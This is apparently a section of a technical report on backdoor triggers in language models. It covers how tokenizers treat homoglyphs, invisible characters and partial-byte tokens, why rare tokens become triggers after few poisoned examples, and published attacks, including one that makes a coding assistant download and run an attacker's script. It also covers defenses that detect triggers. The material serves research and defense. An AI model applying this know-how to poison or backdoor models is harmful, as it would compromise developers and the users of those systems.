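| Tokenizer | "newest" with a Cyrillic first "e" | "newest" with a zero-width space after "new" |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece, no entry for the character | unknown token | unknown token |
| Byte fallback, no entry for the character | n D0 B5 w est | new E2 80 8B est |
| Byte fallback, character in the vocabulary | n е w est | new U+200B est |
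| Byte-level BPE, merges from the four words only | n D0 B5 w est | new E2 80 8B est |
| Byte-level BPE, with merges for D0+B5 and E2+80 | n D0-B5 w est | new E2-80 8B est |

In practice, byte-level vocabularies keep some characters whole and split others across tokens. When Firestone and colleagues split two Serbian words with the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, every token consisted of whole Cyrillic letters. They also split the opening of the *Rigveda*, in Devanagari script, with one of OpenAI's vocabularies. The nine characters became twelve tokens, and the first token held only two of the first letter's three bytes.

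Many recent open models use one of these two byte-based designs. Firestone and colleagues classify Qwen, Llama 3, OLMo, Cohere's Command R and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 as byte-level. They classify Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi-3 and Gemma 1 to 3 as byte-fallback. They know of no controlled comparison of the two designs, so differences in how models such as Gemma and Qwen handle unusual characters may come from their training data rather than their tokenizers.

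A byte-based vocabulary covers every character only if it contains every byte. According to *TokEval*, BPE training software may start with only the byte values in its training sample, and three English-only tokenizers in the suite lack some bytes as a result. If such a tokenizer dropped both D0 and B5, the altered "newest" would reach the model as n|w|est, exactly like the typo "nwest". *TokEval* also notes that byte fallback is off by default in the Hugging Face Tokenizers library, which many developers use to train their own tokenizers.

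Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of faulty vocabulary entries, found that one tokenizer has no token for the byte F1 and substitutes the marker that separates documents in training data. This has little practical effect, since F1 begins only characters in a part of Unicode that is still unassigned, but it shows how a missing byte can turn ordinary input into a control signal.

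### Tokens that hold part of a character

Byte-level BPE ignores character boundaries, so its vocabulary can contain partial UTF-8 tokens, which hold only some of a character's bytes. In byte-fallback vocabularies these tokens are always single bytes, but in byte-level ones they can be longer and include bytes from more than one character. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "ट能", a Devanagari letter with the bytes E0 A4 9F followed by a Chinese character with the bytes E8 83 BD. The tokenizer splits the string into E0 A4 and 9F E8 83 BD, so the second token contains the last byte of the Devanagari letter and the whole Chinese character.

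The second token likely comes from the common Chinese word 功能 ("function"), whose first character also ends in the byte 9F. BPE probably built the token on the way to that word, as it built "safeguar" on the way to "safeguard". If so, the token appeared in training mainly after the first bytes of 功, and hardly ever after the first bytes of a Devanagari letter.

Jang and colleagues hypothesized that partial tokens depend so heavily on their usual neighbors that a model fails to process them next to unfamiliar ones. They found between 1,222 and 2,956 partial tokens in each of five byte-level vocabularies, about 1% of all entries, and then searched for pairs that complete each other and that the tokenizer actually produces. They required each pair to form a string that mixes scripts, because such pairs had probably never appeared in the training data. They also used the method of *Fishing for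 Magikarp* to rank tokens by how well training had shaped their embeddings, and discarded the worse half, so that poorly trained individual tokens could not explain a failure.

Jang and colleagues used four prompts that asked a model, directly or indirectly, to repeat the string, and counted a failure only if the model got it wrong in all four. They compared each pair with a control pair of similarly trained complete tokens. In a second experiment, they encoded the same strings by hand so that no token crossed a character boundary.

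| Model | Pairs of partial tokens | Control pairs | Same strings, split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 (7.8B) | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the most informative, because the tokenizer never produces those hand-made splits and the model cannot have trained on them. Four of the five models still repeated the strings much better when given these splits, which suggests that the partial tokens, rather than the odd mixture of scripts, were the main cause of the errors. Jang and colleagues could not explain why Command-R was an exception. Its vocabulary is about twice the size of the others, which may have affected how well it learned each token.

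The models in these experiments had no backdoors, and no attacker chose their failure to repeat a string. The sample is also small, with at most 100 pairs per model. The relevant finding for an attacker is that well-trained partial tokens can form a pair that the model handles very differently from ordinary text. Such pairs depend on one model's vocabulary, so an attacker would need to know which tokenizer the victim uses. An ordinary homoglyph attack on English has milder effects because the tokenizer usually doesn't split a Cyrillic "е" into partial tokens.

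### One signal or many

If an attacker replaces the "e" in "newest" with a symbol missing from WordPiece's vocabulary, the model receives the same unknown token whichever symbol the attacker chose. A rare mathematical sign in a clean comment also produces the unknown token, so the model cannot distinguish a trigger from an accident.

A character's bytes together identify it, though a single byte may not. The pair D0 B5 stands only for the Cyrillic "е", although D0 begins 64 different characters and B5 also ends the Greek "ε" (CE B5) and the Portuguese "õ" (C3 B5). A model can therefore learn a rule for that letter without changing its response to other foreign characters.

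Whether an unknown token or byte fallback suits an attacker better depends on how consistent the poisoned examples are. If each example contains a different homoglyph, the unknown token replaces them all, so the model gets the same signal every time. Byte fallback would turn them into many different sequences, and the model would have to generalize from these to something like "non-Latin bytes inside an English word". If the attacker always uses the same character, bytes give a narrower trigger that clean text is less likely to set off by chance.

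### Homoglyphs in BERT

The homoglyph attack by Li and colleagues, which reached a 97.91% success rate with 87 poisoned comments, is an example of such pooling. Comments begin with different words, so the look-alikes that replaced their first letters differed from one poisoned comment to the next. In the examples Li and colleagues give, replacing three characters made BERT's tokenizer turn the affected word into the unknown token, even when it normally splits that word into two pieces. They attribute the attack's success to this token, which they describe as a strong signal that the model can tie to the attacker's output.

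They varied the number and position of the replaced characters while keeping the poisoning rate at 3%, or about 880 comments. Each entry in the table is an attack success rate.

| Characters replaced | Front | Middle | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.70% | 68.64% | 85.59% |
| 2 | 94.95% | 94.40% | 92.36% |
| 3 | 98.65% | 96.43% | 94.03% |
| 4 | 99.45% | 97.72% | 95.26% |
| 5 | 99.45% | 96.92% | 95.81% |

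Replacing a second character brings the largest gain, especially in the middle of the text. A second look-alike in the same word would add nothing if the first always produced the unknown token. BERT's vocabulary probably contains some of the look-alikes, so one replacement sometimes leaves a word in ordinary pieces, and each further replacement raises the chance of including a character the vocabulary lacks. Li and colleagues do not test this, but they observe that a rival method, which perturbs words without regard to subword tokenizers, sometimes fails to produce the unknown token.

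The ranking score on clean comments stayed between 94.21% and 95.32% in all 15 settings, about the same as without a backdoor. Chance appearances of the unknown token in clean comments therefore did not measurably lower the score on this dataset.

These results are from 2021 and concern a classifier that its owner fine-tuned for one task. They are good evidence that the unknown token works as a trigger, but a model with byte fallback or byte-level BPE would never receive that token. The figure of 87 examples should not be applied to such models, because their tokenizers would turn different look-alikes into different byte sequences instead of one repeated token. An attacker could avoid this problem by using the same look-alike in every example.

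### Zero-width characters and BERT's cleaning step

Chen and colleagues explain their invisible triggers the same way. They write that a zero-width character causes the tokenizer to output the unknown token for the word, and that the model learns to connect that token with the target label. Triggers placed at the end of a text worked in 99.9% of cases on IMDB film reviews, 99.3% on Amazon reviews and 100% on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five sentiment labels. Accuracy on clean text fell by 0.1 points on the first two datasets and rose by 1.5 on the third.

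The explanation does not fit BERT's standard tokenizer, which BERT-large-cased, the model Chen and colleagues chose for SST-5, would normally use. Before WordPiece runs, Google's code deletes every character whose Unicode category begins with "C", except the tab, newline and carriage return, which it turns into spaces. It therefore deletes the zero-width space (category Cf) and the other ASCII control characters (Cc). Hugging Face's version of the tokenizer (2018) does the same for both cased and uncased models. So does the company's newer library, listed on docs.rs as *tokenizers 0.22.2*, unless the user turns the cleaning off.

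With these settings, "ideas" with a zero-width space inside reaches BERT as plain "ideas". The trigger would be removed before the text reached the model, so no training procedure could produce both 100% attack success and normal accuracy, since the same input would need two different outputs. The reported result must therefore come from a pipeline that let the characters through. Hugging Face's tokenizer has an option that skips the preliminary steps and passes text straight to WordPiece. With that option on, the loop finds no match for the zero-width space and outputs the unknown token, as Chen and colleagues describe. Their account can be right for their experiment but wrong for anyone who loads BERT with its defaults.

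The IMDB and Amazon experiments used a different kind of model, an LSTM, which reads a text word by word in order. A vocabulary of whole words has no way to represent a misspelled word or one with an invisible character, so the unknown token is a natural outcome there. One result is still hard to reconcile with it. On IMDB, with 10% of the training set poisoned, Chen and colleagues inserted one, two or three invisible characters into a word:

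| Characters inserted | Start of text | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 71.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |

If one invisible character makes a word unknown, a second and third should change nothing, yet attack success in the middle of the text rises from 71.8% to 99.6%. The difference may be chance, since the table gives only one figure per setting, or the preprocessing may have treated some of the characters differently. With a whole-word vocabulary, rare names and typos also make unknown tokens common in clean text, so they are harder to learn as a trigger. An LSTM's output depends most directly on the last words it reads, which would help explain why triggers worked best at the end of the text.

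Some invisible characters would survive BERT's default cleaning. Variation selectors, which choose between alternative forms of the preceding character and have no shape of their own, belong to Unicode category Mn. Google's code removes that category only when it also lowercases the text, so a cased BERT model would receive them. Homoglyphs are letters and pass through cleaning in both cased and uncased models, so cleaning doesn't affect the attack by Li and colleagues. Other systems convert look-alikes to a standard form through Unicode normalization, which may remove the homoglyphs too.

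### A Cyrillic letter in an image generator

A backdoor in a text-to-image system shows how a trigger works when the tokenizer keeps the character's identity. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) attacked Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Its text encoder turns the description into vectors that guide the image generator. The encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions.

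Struppek and colleagues specify that the encoder uses a lowercased form of BPE. CLIP's BPE is byte-level, like GPT-2's, so it has no unknown token and represents an unusual letter as its bytes or as a token built from them. The usual trigger in their experiments is the Cyrillic "о" (U+043E), whose bytes are D0 BE. In their main example, a prompt for boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley when it contains a Cyrillic "о".

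The attacker in this scenario does more than poison data. They download the public encoder, plant the backdoor and distribute the altered copy, for instance through a web address that resembles the official one. The training uses two copies of the encoder. The "teacher" stays as it was, and only the "student" changes, so as to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}$$

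The utility loss is small when the student's vectors for clean prompts match the teacher's. The backdoor loss is small when the student's vector for a prompt with the trigger matches the teacher's vector for a different text that the attacker chose. The weight β balances the two losses. Both use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

The chosen text can be a fixed description, such as one of Rick Astley, or a modified version of the original prompt. For a fixed description, the attacker replaces every Latin "o" in the training prompts with the Cyrillic letter, and the student learns to ignore the rest of the prompt. For a modified prompt, the attacker replaces a single letter, and the chosen text swaps the affected word for an attribute, such as a style. The image then follows the user's request apart from that attribute. Planting one backdoor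 takes less than two minutes. It needs only a collection of English text because the procedure creates its own triggers and targets.

An attacker who controls the training can present the trigger as often as necessary, so the speed of this attack is weak evidence of how many poisoned examples it would take to plant a backdoor during a victim's own training run. The attack does show that a model can attach a precise behavior to a single foreign letter without using the unknown token. Struppek and colleagues also designed the attack to plant several backdoors in one encoder. The Cyrillic "о" (D0 BE) and the Greek "ο" (CE BF) look the same to a user, but their bytes differ, so each can activate its own backdoor.

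## Why a rare token becomes a trigger after few examples

Unlike Struppek and colleagues, an attacker who only poisons data has a limited number of examples, and the model may learn something different about the same token from the clean data. The number of examples the attacker needs therefore depends on how often the token occurs in clean text.

### The gradient of an unused token

Training adjusts each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the loss changes when that parameter changes. A very simple classifier shows what this means for embeddings. It averages the embeddings of a text's *T* tokens, multiplies the average by a weight vector *w* to get a score, and converts the score into a probability *p* that the text has the target label. Let *y* be 1 if the text does have that label and 0 if not. If token *t* occurs *c*<sub>t</sub> times in the text, the gradient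 of the usual loss (cross-entropy) for its embedding *e*<sub>t</sub> is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_t}=\frac{c_t}{T}\,(p-y)\,w$$

If a text does not contain the token, *c*<sub>t</sub> = 0 and the gradient is exactly zero. The formula for a real language model is far longer, but the gradient is still zero for such a text, because an embedding enters the computation only at positions where its token occurs.

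Thousands of reviews push the embedding of a frequent word such as "film", the positive ones along *w* and the negative ones against it. A token absent from clean data gets no such pushes, so the poisoned examples have no meaning learned from that data to overcome, and later clean examples do not push the embedding back.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, can strengthen this effect. Most language models train with a variant of Adam, which keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. With the default settings, each step keeps 90% of the first average and 99.9% of the second. If a token has not occurred for thousands of steps, both averages are close to zero. One occurrence with gradient *g* then sets them to 0.1*g* and 0.001*g*², so the update is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times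 the learning rate, however small *g* is. Because the averages fade gradually, the embedding keeps moving in the same direction over later steps, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate. For a frequent token, gradients of opposite sign partly cancel in the first average but not in the second, so each occurrence moves the embedding less. This calculation ignores a small constant in Adam's denominator, which reduces the update when gradients are extremely small. Many training runs also use weight decay, which slightly shrinks the embeddings at every step, even those of absent tokens.

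This argument applies only to the embedding. A backdoor also depends on the layers that turn the embedding into an output, and every clean example updates those layers.

### Shared input and output embeddings

A model that generates text has a second table for its output. At each position it computes a vector *h*, multiplies *h* by the output row *u*<sub>v</sub> of every vocabulary entry *v*, and converts the results into probabilities *p*<sub>v</sub> for the next token. The gradient for an output row at one position is

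$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_v}=(p_v-y_v)\,h$$

where *y*<sub>v</sub> is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. This gradient is never exactly zero, so every position in every text moves the output row of every token, including those that never occur.

If the input and output tables are separate, these updates don't change the input embeddings. Some models, including GPT-2, use one table for both, so each row receives the sum of the two gradients and clean text moves a rare token's embedding. The gradient from clean text is proportional to the probability that the model gives the token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that probability is about one in 100,000 at the start of training and soon becomes lower, although Adam's rescaling partly makes up for the small gradient.

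The push makes the model less likely to output the token in ordinary contexts. It doesn't teach the model what should follow the token when it appears in the input, so it can weaken a backdoor only as a side effect. Fine-tuning a BERT classifier doesn't produce this push. BERT shares its input and output tables during pretraining, but fine-tuning for classification replaces the output table with a small layer that scores only the labels.

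### RIPPLe and embedding replacement

An early attack exploited this gap in fine-tuning. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) considered an attacker who publishes a tampered version of BERT that victims then fine-tune on their own clean data. The triggers were five short strings, "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each occurring fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books. Kurita and colleagues reasoned that fine-tuning would overwrite a backdoor attached to a common word such as "the", whereas the embedding of a rare string would barely change because its gradient would be close to zero.

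They therefore replaced the embeddings of the triggers before doing anything else:

1. They trained a simple classifier on word counts to find words that indicate the target label, such as "great" for positive reviews, and gave extra weight to frequent words because those are more likely to carry over to a different dataset.
2. They took the ten highest-scoring words, looked up their embeddings in a model fine-tuned on clean data, and averaged them.
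3. They gave this average to all the trigger strings.

The model then represented "cf" as a blend of ten words of praise. The second part of the attack, RIPPLe, trains the rest of the model on poisoned data with a penalty whenever the poisoning gradient and the victim's expected fine-tuning gradient point in opposite directions.

With the standard fine-tuning settings, almost every version of the attack turned 100% of negative film reviews positive, including plain poisoning without either technique. The versions differed when the victim used a higher learning rate and smaller batches. If the attacker knew the victim's dataset, plain poisoning then flipped 39.5% of reviews, RIPPLe 50.5%, and RIPPLe with replaced embeddings 63.1%. Replacing only the embeddings flipped 38.6%, compared with 6.3% for an untampered model. This is the clearest support for the gradient argument, because much of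 the effect of the replaced embeddings survived fine-tuning. However, Kurita and colleagues did not run the same attack with common words, so they did not measure how much rarity contributed. The attack also requires control of the published model, which an attacker who only poisons data does not have.

### A counting estimate

Simple counting gives a first estimate of how many poisoned examples a data-poisoning attacker needs. Suppose *n* clean examples contain the trigger token, a fraction *q* of them already have the target label, and the attacker adds *m* poisoned examples that all have it. If a model could see nothing except whether the token was present, the loss would be lowest when the predicted probability of the target label equaled that label's share among the examples with the token:

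$$s=\frac{m+qn}{m+n}\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{s-q}{1-s}\,n$$

In a dataset with two equally common labels, *q* is about 0.5 for a neutral word, so the attacker needs *m* = 4*n* to reach a share of 90%. The ratio *m*/*n* is the exposure ratio, the number of poisoned occurrences of the trigger for each natural one.

| Natural uses | Poisoned examples for a 90% share | For a 99% share |
|---|---|---|
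| 10 | 40 | 490 |
| 100 | 400 | 4,900 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 49,000 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so adding a million clean examples without the token leaves the share unchanged. Adding ten clean examples that contain the token raises the number of poisoned examples required by 40.

The estimate leaves out a good deal:

- A real model reads the whole text. It can learn that a word means one thing in its usual place and another where it does not belong.
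- Learning takes a certain number of updates. For a token with no natural uses, the formula gives a share of 100% after a single poisoned example, which is far too optimistic.
- A classifier outputs whichever label is most probable, so a share only slightly above 50% can be enough to change its answer.
- A pretrained model may already have a strong association with the token.

The first and third omissions make the estimate too high for common words, and the second makes it too low for absent ones.

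### Measured requirements for common and rare words

Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, a defense against backdoors in text classifiers, measured the requirement directly. They used 42,500 film reviews from IMDB, inserted a trigger word at a random position in some of them, labeled those reviews positive and fine-tuned BERT. For each word, they looked for the lowest poisoning rate that gave an attack success rate above 90%. This rate rose almost in a straight line with the word's document frequency ρ, the share of reviews that contain the word. They summarized the results with a line drawn beneath the measurements:

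$$\text{poisoning rate}\ \ge\ 0.092\,\rho+0.15$$

Both rates are percentages. The threshold that Li, Mekala and colleagues list for "charter", a rare word, confirms this, since it is 65 reviews, or 0.15% of 42,500. In numbers of reviews, the line becomes *m* ≥ 0.092*n* + 64.

The next table compares their thresholds with the counting estimate. The number of natural uses is approximate because it was calculated backward from their line.

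| Trigger word | Reviews that contain it | Threshold in *BFClass* | Counting estimate, 4*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| charter | 14 | 65 | 56 |
| wrong | 1,200 | 176 | 4,900 |
| director | 2,400 | 282 | 9,500 |
| the | 39,000 | 3,679 | 157,000 |

The counting estimate correctly predicts that more common words need more poisoned reviews, but it is far too high for them. According to the line, one poisoned review offsets about 11 natural uses, while the estimate requires four poisoned reviews for each natural use. For "the", that is more poisoned reviews than the dataset contains. The likely reason is that a "the" inserted at random usually breaks the grammar, and BERT can learn to respond to the misplaced word and ignore the others. Li, Mekala and colleagues did not test this, but another of their results also shows that the count is not all that matters. With 0.5% of reviews poisoned, "director"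 worked in 99.56% of cases when it was always in the same position and in only 22.85% when its position varied.

They repeated the measurements with a smaller network and with XLNet, a model similar to BERT, and found that the line became flatter as the number of parameters grew. Larger models needed less poisoned data to override a word's natural uses.

The constant term, 64 reviews, is the number required for a word to become a trigger if it never appears in clean data. Li, Mekala and colleagues treat this number as a percentage and apply it to smaller datasets, which lowers it to 13 examples. Measurements on a single dataset cannot show whether the requirement is a fixed percentage or a fixed number.

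### A near-constant number of documents

Evidence from much larger experiments favors a fixed number of poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

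The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues repeated each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

The counting formula fits this result if clean data almost never contains the trigger, because extra clean data then adds almost nothing to *n*. If the trigger had occurred naturally at a steady rate, the largest dataset would have contained about 22 times as many natural uses as the smallest, and the number of poisoned documents needed would have grown to match. A few natural uses would not change the result. Natural text almost never turns to gibberish after a particular word, so *q* is about zero, and a 90% share requires *m* = 9*n*. By that rule, 250 documents could reach a 90% share despite about 27 natural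 uses, or one in every 10 billion tokens for the largest model.

Souly and colleagues did not count how often the trigger occurs naturally, and they do not attribute the result to its rarity. They point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean data. The embedding argument also applies only partly here. Angle brackets and capital letters are ordinary characters, so a subword tokenizer probably splits the trigger into a rare sequence of familiar tokens, whose embeddings are constantly updated during training on clean text.

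The failure with 100 documents is evidence that learning the rule takes a minimum number of updates. Souly and colleagues found more evidence in smaller experiments. When they put more poisoned samples in each batch (the group of examples used for one update), the model needed more of them in total, presumably because the samples were spread over fewer updates. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

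In another fine-tuning series, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted these results with a formula in which the number of poisoned examples required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in data adds only about five poisoned examples. The trigger was three Latin-looking words, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", which hardly any clean example would contain.

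Training on clean data weakened these backdoors, even though the data rarely or never contained the trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model from the open Pythia family on clean text, its German-switching backdoor faded slowly. The backdoor almost disappeared after they trained the model to answer German questions in English, which taught it not to switch languages without being asked. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%. Training can therefore suppress the attacker's behavior through the layers it shares with normal behavior, even if the trigger never appears in the training data.

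In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into command-line assistants using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the assistant run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's script. One trigger was a run of ten rare punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic".

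After the clean training, the largest model ran the command for 10.5% of requests with the rare string and 92.7% of those with the ordinary path. A request counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Hu and colleagues also tried only 2,500 poisoned documents, for the rare string alone, and the rate was 1.4%. That number of documents is ten times what Souly and colleagues needed, but the behavior was more complex and had to survive several further stages of training.

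The experiment shows that a string can be almost absent from clean data and still make a weak trigger. It does not show that rare strings make worse triggers, because the path was part of the user's own request, while the rare string sat in an unrelated block of text attached to the task. Hu and colleagues also inserted the rare string on its own at a random place in the task, and the success rate was similar, at 12.5%. Even then, the path had an advantage, because a request that mentions a file gives the assistant a natural reason to act on it.

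### The direction in which clean data varies least

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) give the same idea a more general, geometric form in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. They treat a trigger as a fixed vector η that the attacker adds to an input, which can itself be an embedding. The attack succeeds if, as the dataset grows, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as a clean model's.

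Wang and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs, the best trigger η of a given length points in the direction in which clean inputs vary least. A rough calculation shows why. If clean inputs have variance σ² in the trigger's direction, the chance that one of them lies as far out as the trigger falls roughly as exp(−‖η‖²/2σ²). For such overlaps to become rarer as the number of training examples *N* grows, ‖η‖² must grow in proportion to σ² ln *N*, so a short trigger is enough when the variance is small.

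Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any magnitude works if it points in a direction in which clean inputs do not vary. An unused token provides such a direction if each text is represented as a list of counts, one for every vocabulary entry. The count for a Cyrillic "е" is zero in every clean English review, so adding one puts the review where no clean review lies. The change is tiny on screen, but no clean data can weaken the token's link to the attacker's label. Counts of "the" vary widely, so one more barely distinguishes a poisoned review from a clean one.

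An illustration of the theorem uses 100 points from two groups in a plane, 20% of them poisoned. The points varied more along the line between the groups than across it. The model made the fewest errors on triggered inputs when the trigger pointed across the line.

The theory explains which trigger to choose better than it explains why so few examples are enough. The proofs assume a fixed poisoning rate, and Wang and colleagues leave open what happens as the rate shrinks toward zero. Their upper limit on the error for triggered inputs contains the factor 1/ρ, where ρ is the poisoning rate. The largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues had a poisoning rate of 0.00016%, which makes this factor 625,000, so the limit guarantees nothing.

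### When a stronger trigger works less well

Wang and colleagues also conclude that a longer trigger makes a better attack, which holds when the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fixed the trigger's strength at test time and varied only its strength α in the training data. This matches an attacker who can edit training examples freely but has to keep the test-time edit small.

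They analyzed linear classifiers for data with about as many dimensions as examples, and found that the attack is most effective at a moderate α. For the squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight that the model gives to the trigger follows the form

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^{2}}$$

where *A*, *B* and *C* do not depend on α. The weight grows at first, peaks at α = √(*B*/*C*), and then falls toward zero. With all three constants equal to 1, it is 0.40 at α = 0.5, 0.50 at the peak of α = 1, and 0.10 at α = 10.

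The model learns a smaller weight when the training trigger is stronger because it needs less weight to fit the poisoned examples. Suppose the trigger has to add 3 points to a score for the model to classify those examples correctly. At a training strength of 1, the model needs a weight of 3, but at a strength of 6 it needs only 0.5. If the trigger has a strength of 0.5 at test time, it adds 1.5 points with the larger weight and 0.25 with the smaller one. The stronger training trigger also reduces clean accuracy less, since the model can fit the poisoned examples without changing much else.

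Flynn and colleagues confirmed that the low-variance direction is the most effective. They observed the same patterns in ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, which they trained on two classes of small photographs with 5% of the examples poisoned. They did not test text, where a token is either present or absent, so the nearest equivalent to trigger strength is the number of altered characters. If the result carries over, an attacker who trains a model with several homoglyphs per example and later uses only one should expect a weaker response than an attacker who uses one throughout. The homoglyph experiments on BERT compared triggers of different sizes but kept each trigger the same size in training and use, so they do not test this.

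### How rarity exposes a trigger

A rare trigger is clearly visible in the training labels. Li, Mekala and colleagues measure this with label purity, the share of examples containing a word that have that word's most common label. For a trigger, this is the share *s* from the counting estimate, but the defender computes it from the data. Suppose an attacker uses a word with 14 natural uses and poisons 65 reviews. Its purity is (65 + 7)/(65 + 14), or 91%. Most neutral words that occur in 79 reviews of a balanced dataset would be close to 50%. In a plot of purity against frequency, the rare triggers stood out from the other words. Strongly positive or negative words also have high purity, so a defender would still have to check the outliers.

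A word of medium frequency is harder to spot. For "director", with about 2,400 natural uses and 425 poisoned reviews, the purity is only (425 + 1,200)/(425 + 2,400), or 58%. Li, Mekala and colleagues therefore consider medium-frequency words at random positions the best choice for an attacker, although they require several times as many poisoned examples.

Their defense found these triggers too. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognize replaced words, to mark the most out-of-place word in each review. It then counts how often each word is marked in reviews of one label and compares that count with the threshold from their line. "Director" was marked 393 times against a threshold of 282, and "the" 713 times against a threshold of 3,679, so only "director" counted as a trigger. The method identified all the triggers in three datasets with no false positives and removed about 95%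 or more of the poisoned examples.

A defender without the training data can search the finished model for triggers. Kurita and colleagues inserted every word in the vocabulary into sample texts and plotted how often each word changed the model's answer against its frequency in books. In the sentiment and toxicity models, the triggers formed a cluster of rare words with an unusually strong effect. They were harder to see in the spam model, where the attack was weaker.

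### How rarity limits the spread of a backdoor

A rare trigger is also a disadvantage for an attacker who wants a backdoor to pass from one model to another. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2, each into a clean copy of the model, using Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The backdoors were meant to make the models answer harmful requests.

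| Backdoor | Teacher's attack success | Student's attack success |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| MTBA | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | 36.7% | 3.7% |
| Sleeper | 21.0% | 5.7% |
| VPI | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| RLHF-p | 93.3% | 2.0% |

No student's success rate exceeded 6%, and for half of the backdoors it was no higher than the student's rate of harmful answers without any trigger. De Muri and colleagues found the triggers in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or in none. Because of this rarity, which also protects a trigger from correction, the student had almost no examples of the teacher's response to a trigger to learn from during distillation.

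They then avoided this problem by building each trigger from several tokens that were individually common in the expected distillation data but seldom appeared together. The teacher behaved normally when only some of the tokens were present, but each token shifted its output probabilities slightly toward the harmful behavior, and the student learned these shifts from clean text. Attack success in the students reached about 60%, while students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers 10 to 20% of the time. The backdoor often transferred even when the attacker had guessed the wrong dataset. This attacker has to train and publish the teacher, which takes far more access than adding a few documents to someone else's data.

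## Under-trained tokens and their use as triggers

By the counting estimate, the trigger that needs the least poisoned data is one that clean data never contains. Most subword vocabularies include tokens that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. These are called under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens, since a model that receives one often behaves strangely. They seem well suited as triggers, but an attacker who can only supply text can use one only if some text makes the tokenizer output it, and for some of these tokens no such text exists.

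The best-known case is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary that includes the leading space. *GlitchMiner* (2024) credits Rumbelow and colleagues with the discovery. According to *GlitchProber* (2024), the first discussions were on the forum LessWrong and covered this and other tokens, such as "petertodd", that gave strange results in GPT-2 and GPT-J. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 to repeat the Magikarp string, and it answered "Distribute".

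### How a vocabulary acquires such tokens

Developers usually train a tokenizer separately from the model, on a smaller sample of text, and many reuse a tokenizer made for another model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's sample but missing from the model's data becomes an under-trained token. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo counted such tokens in models that share a vocabulary.

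| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 |

GPT-J and Phi-2 use the tokenizer OpenAI made for GPT-2, but they learned from different text and have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. Among them is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which passed the check for under-trained tokens in GPT-2 itself. The contrast is sharper for the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. Its developers trained both the tokenizer and the GPT-NeoX model on The Pile, and only 10 tokens failed the check. OLMo uses the same tokenizer with different training data, and 178 tokens failed.

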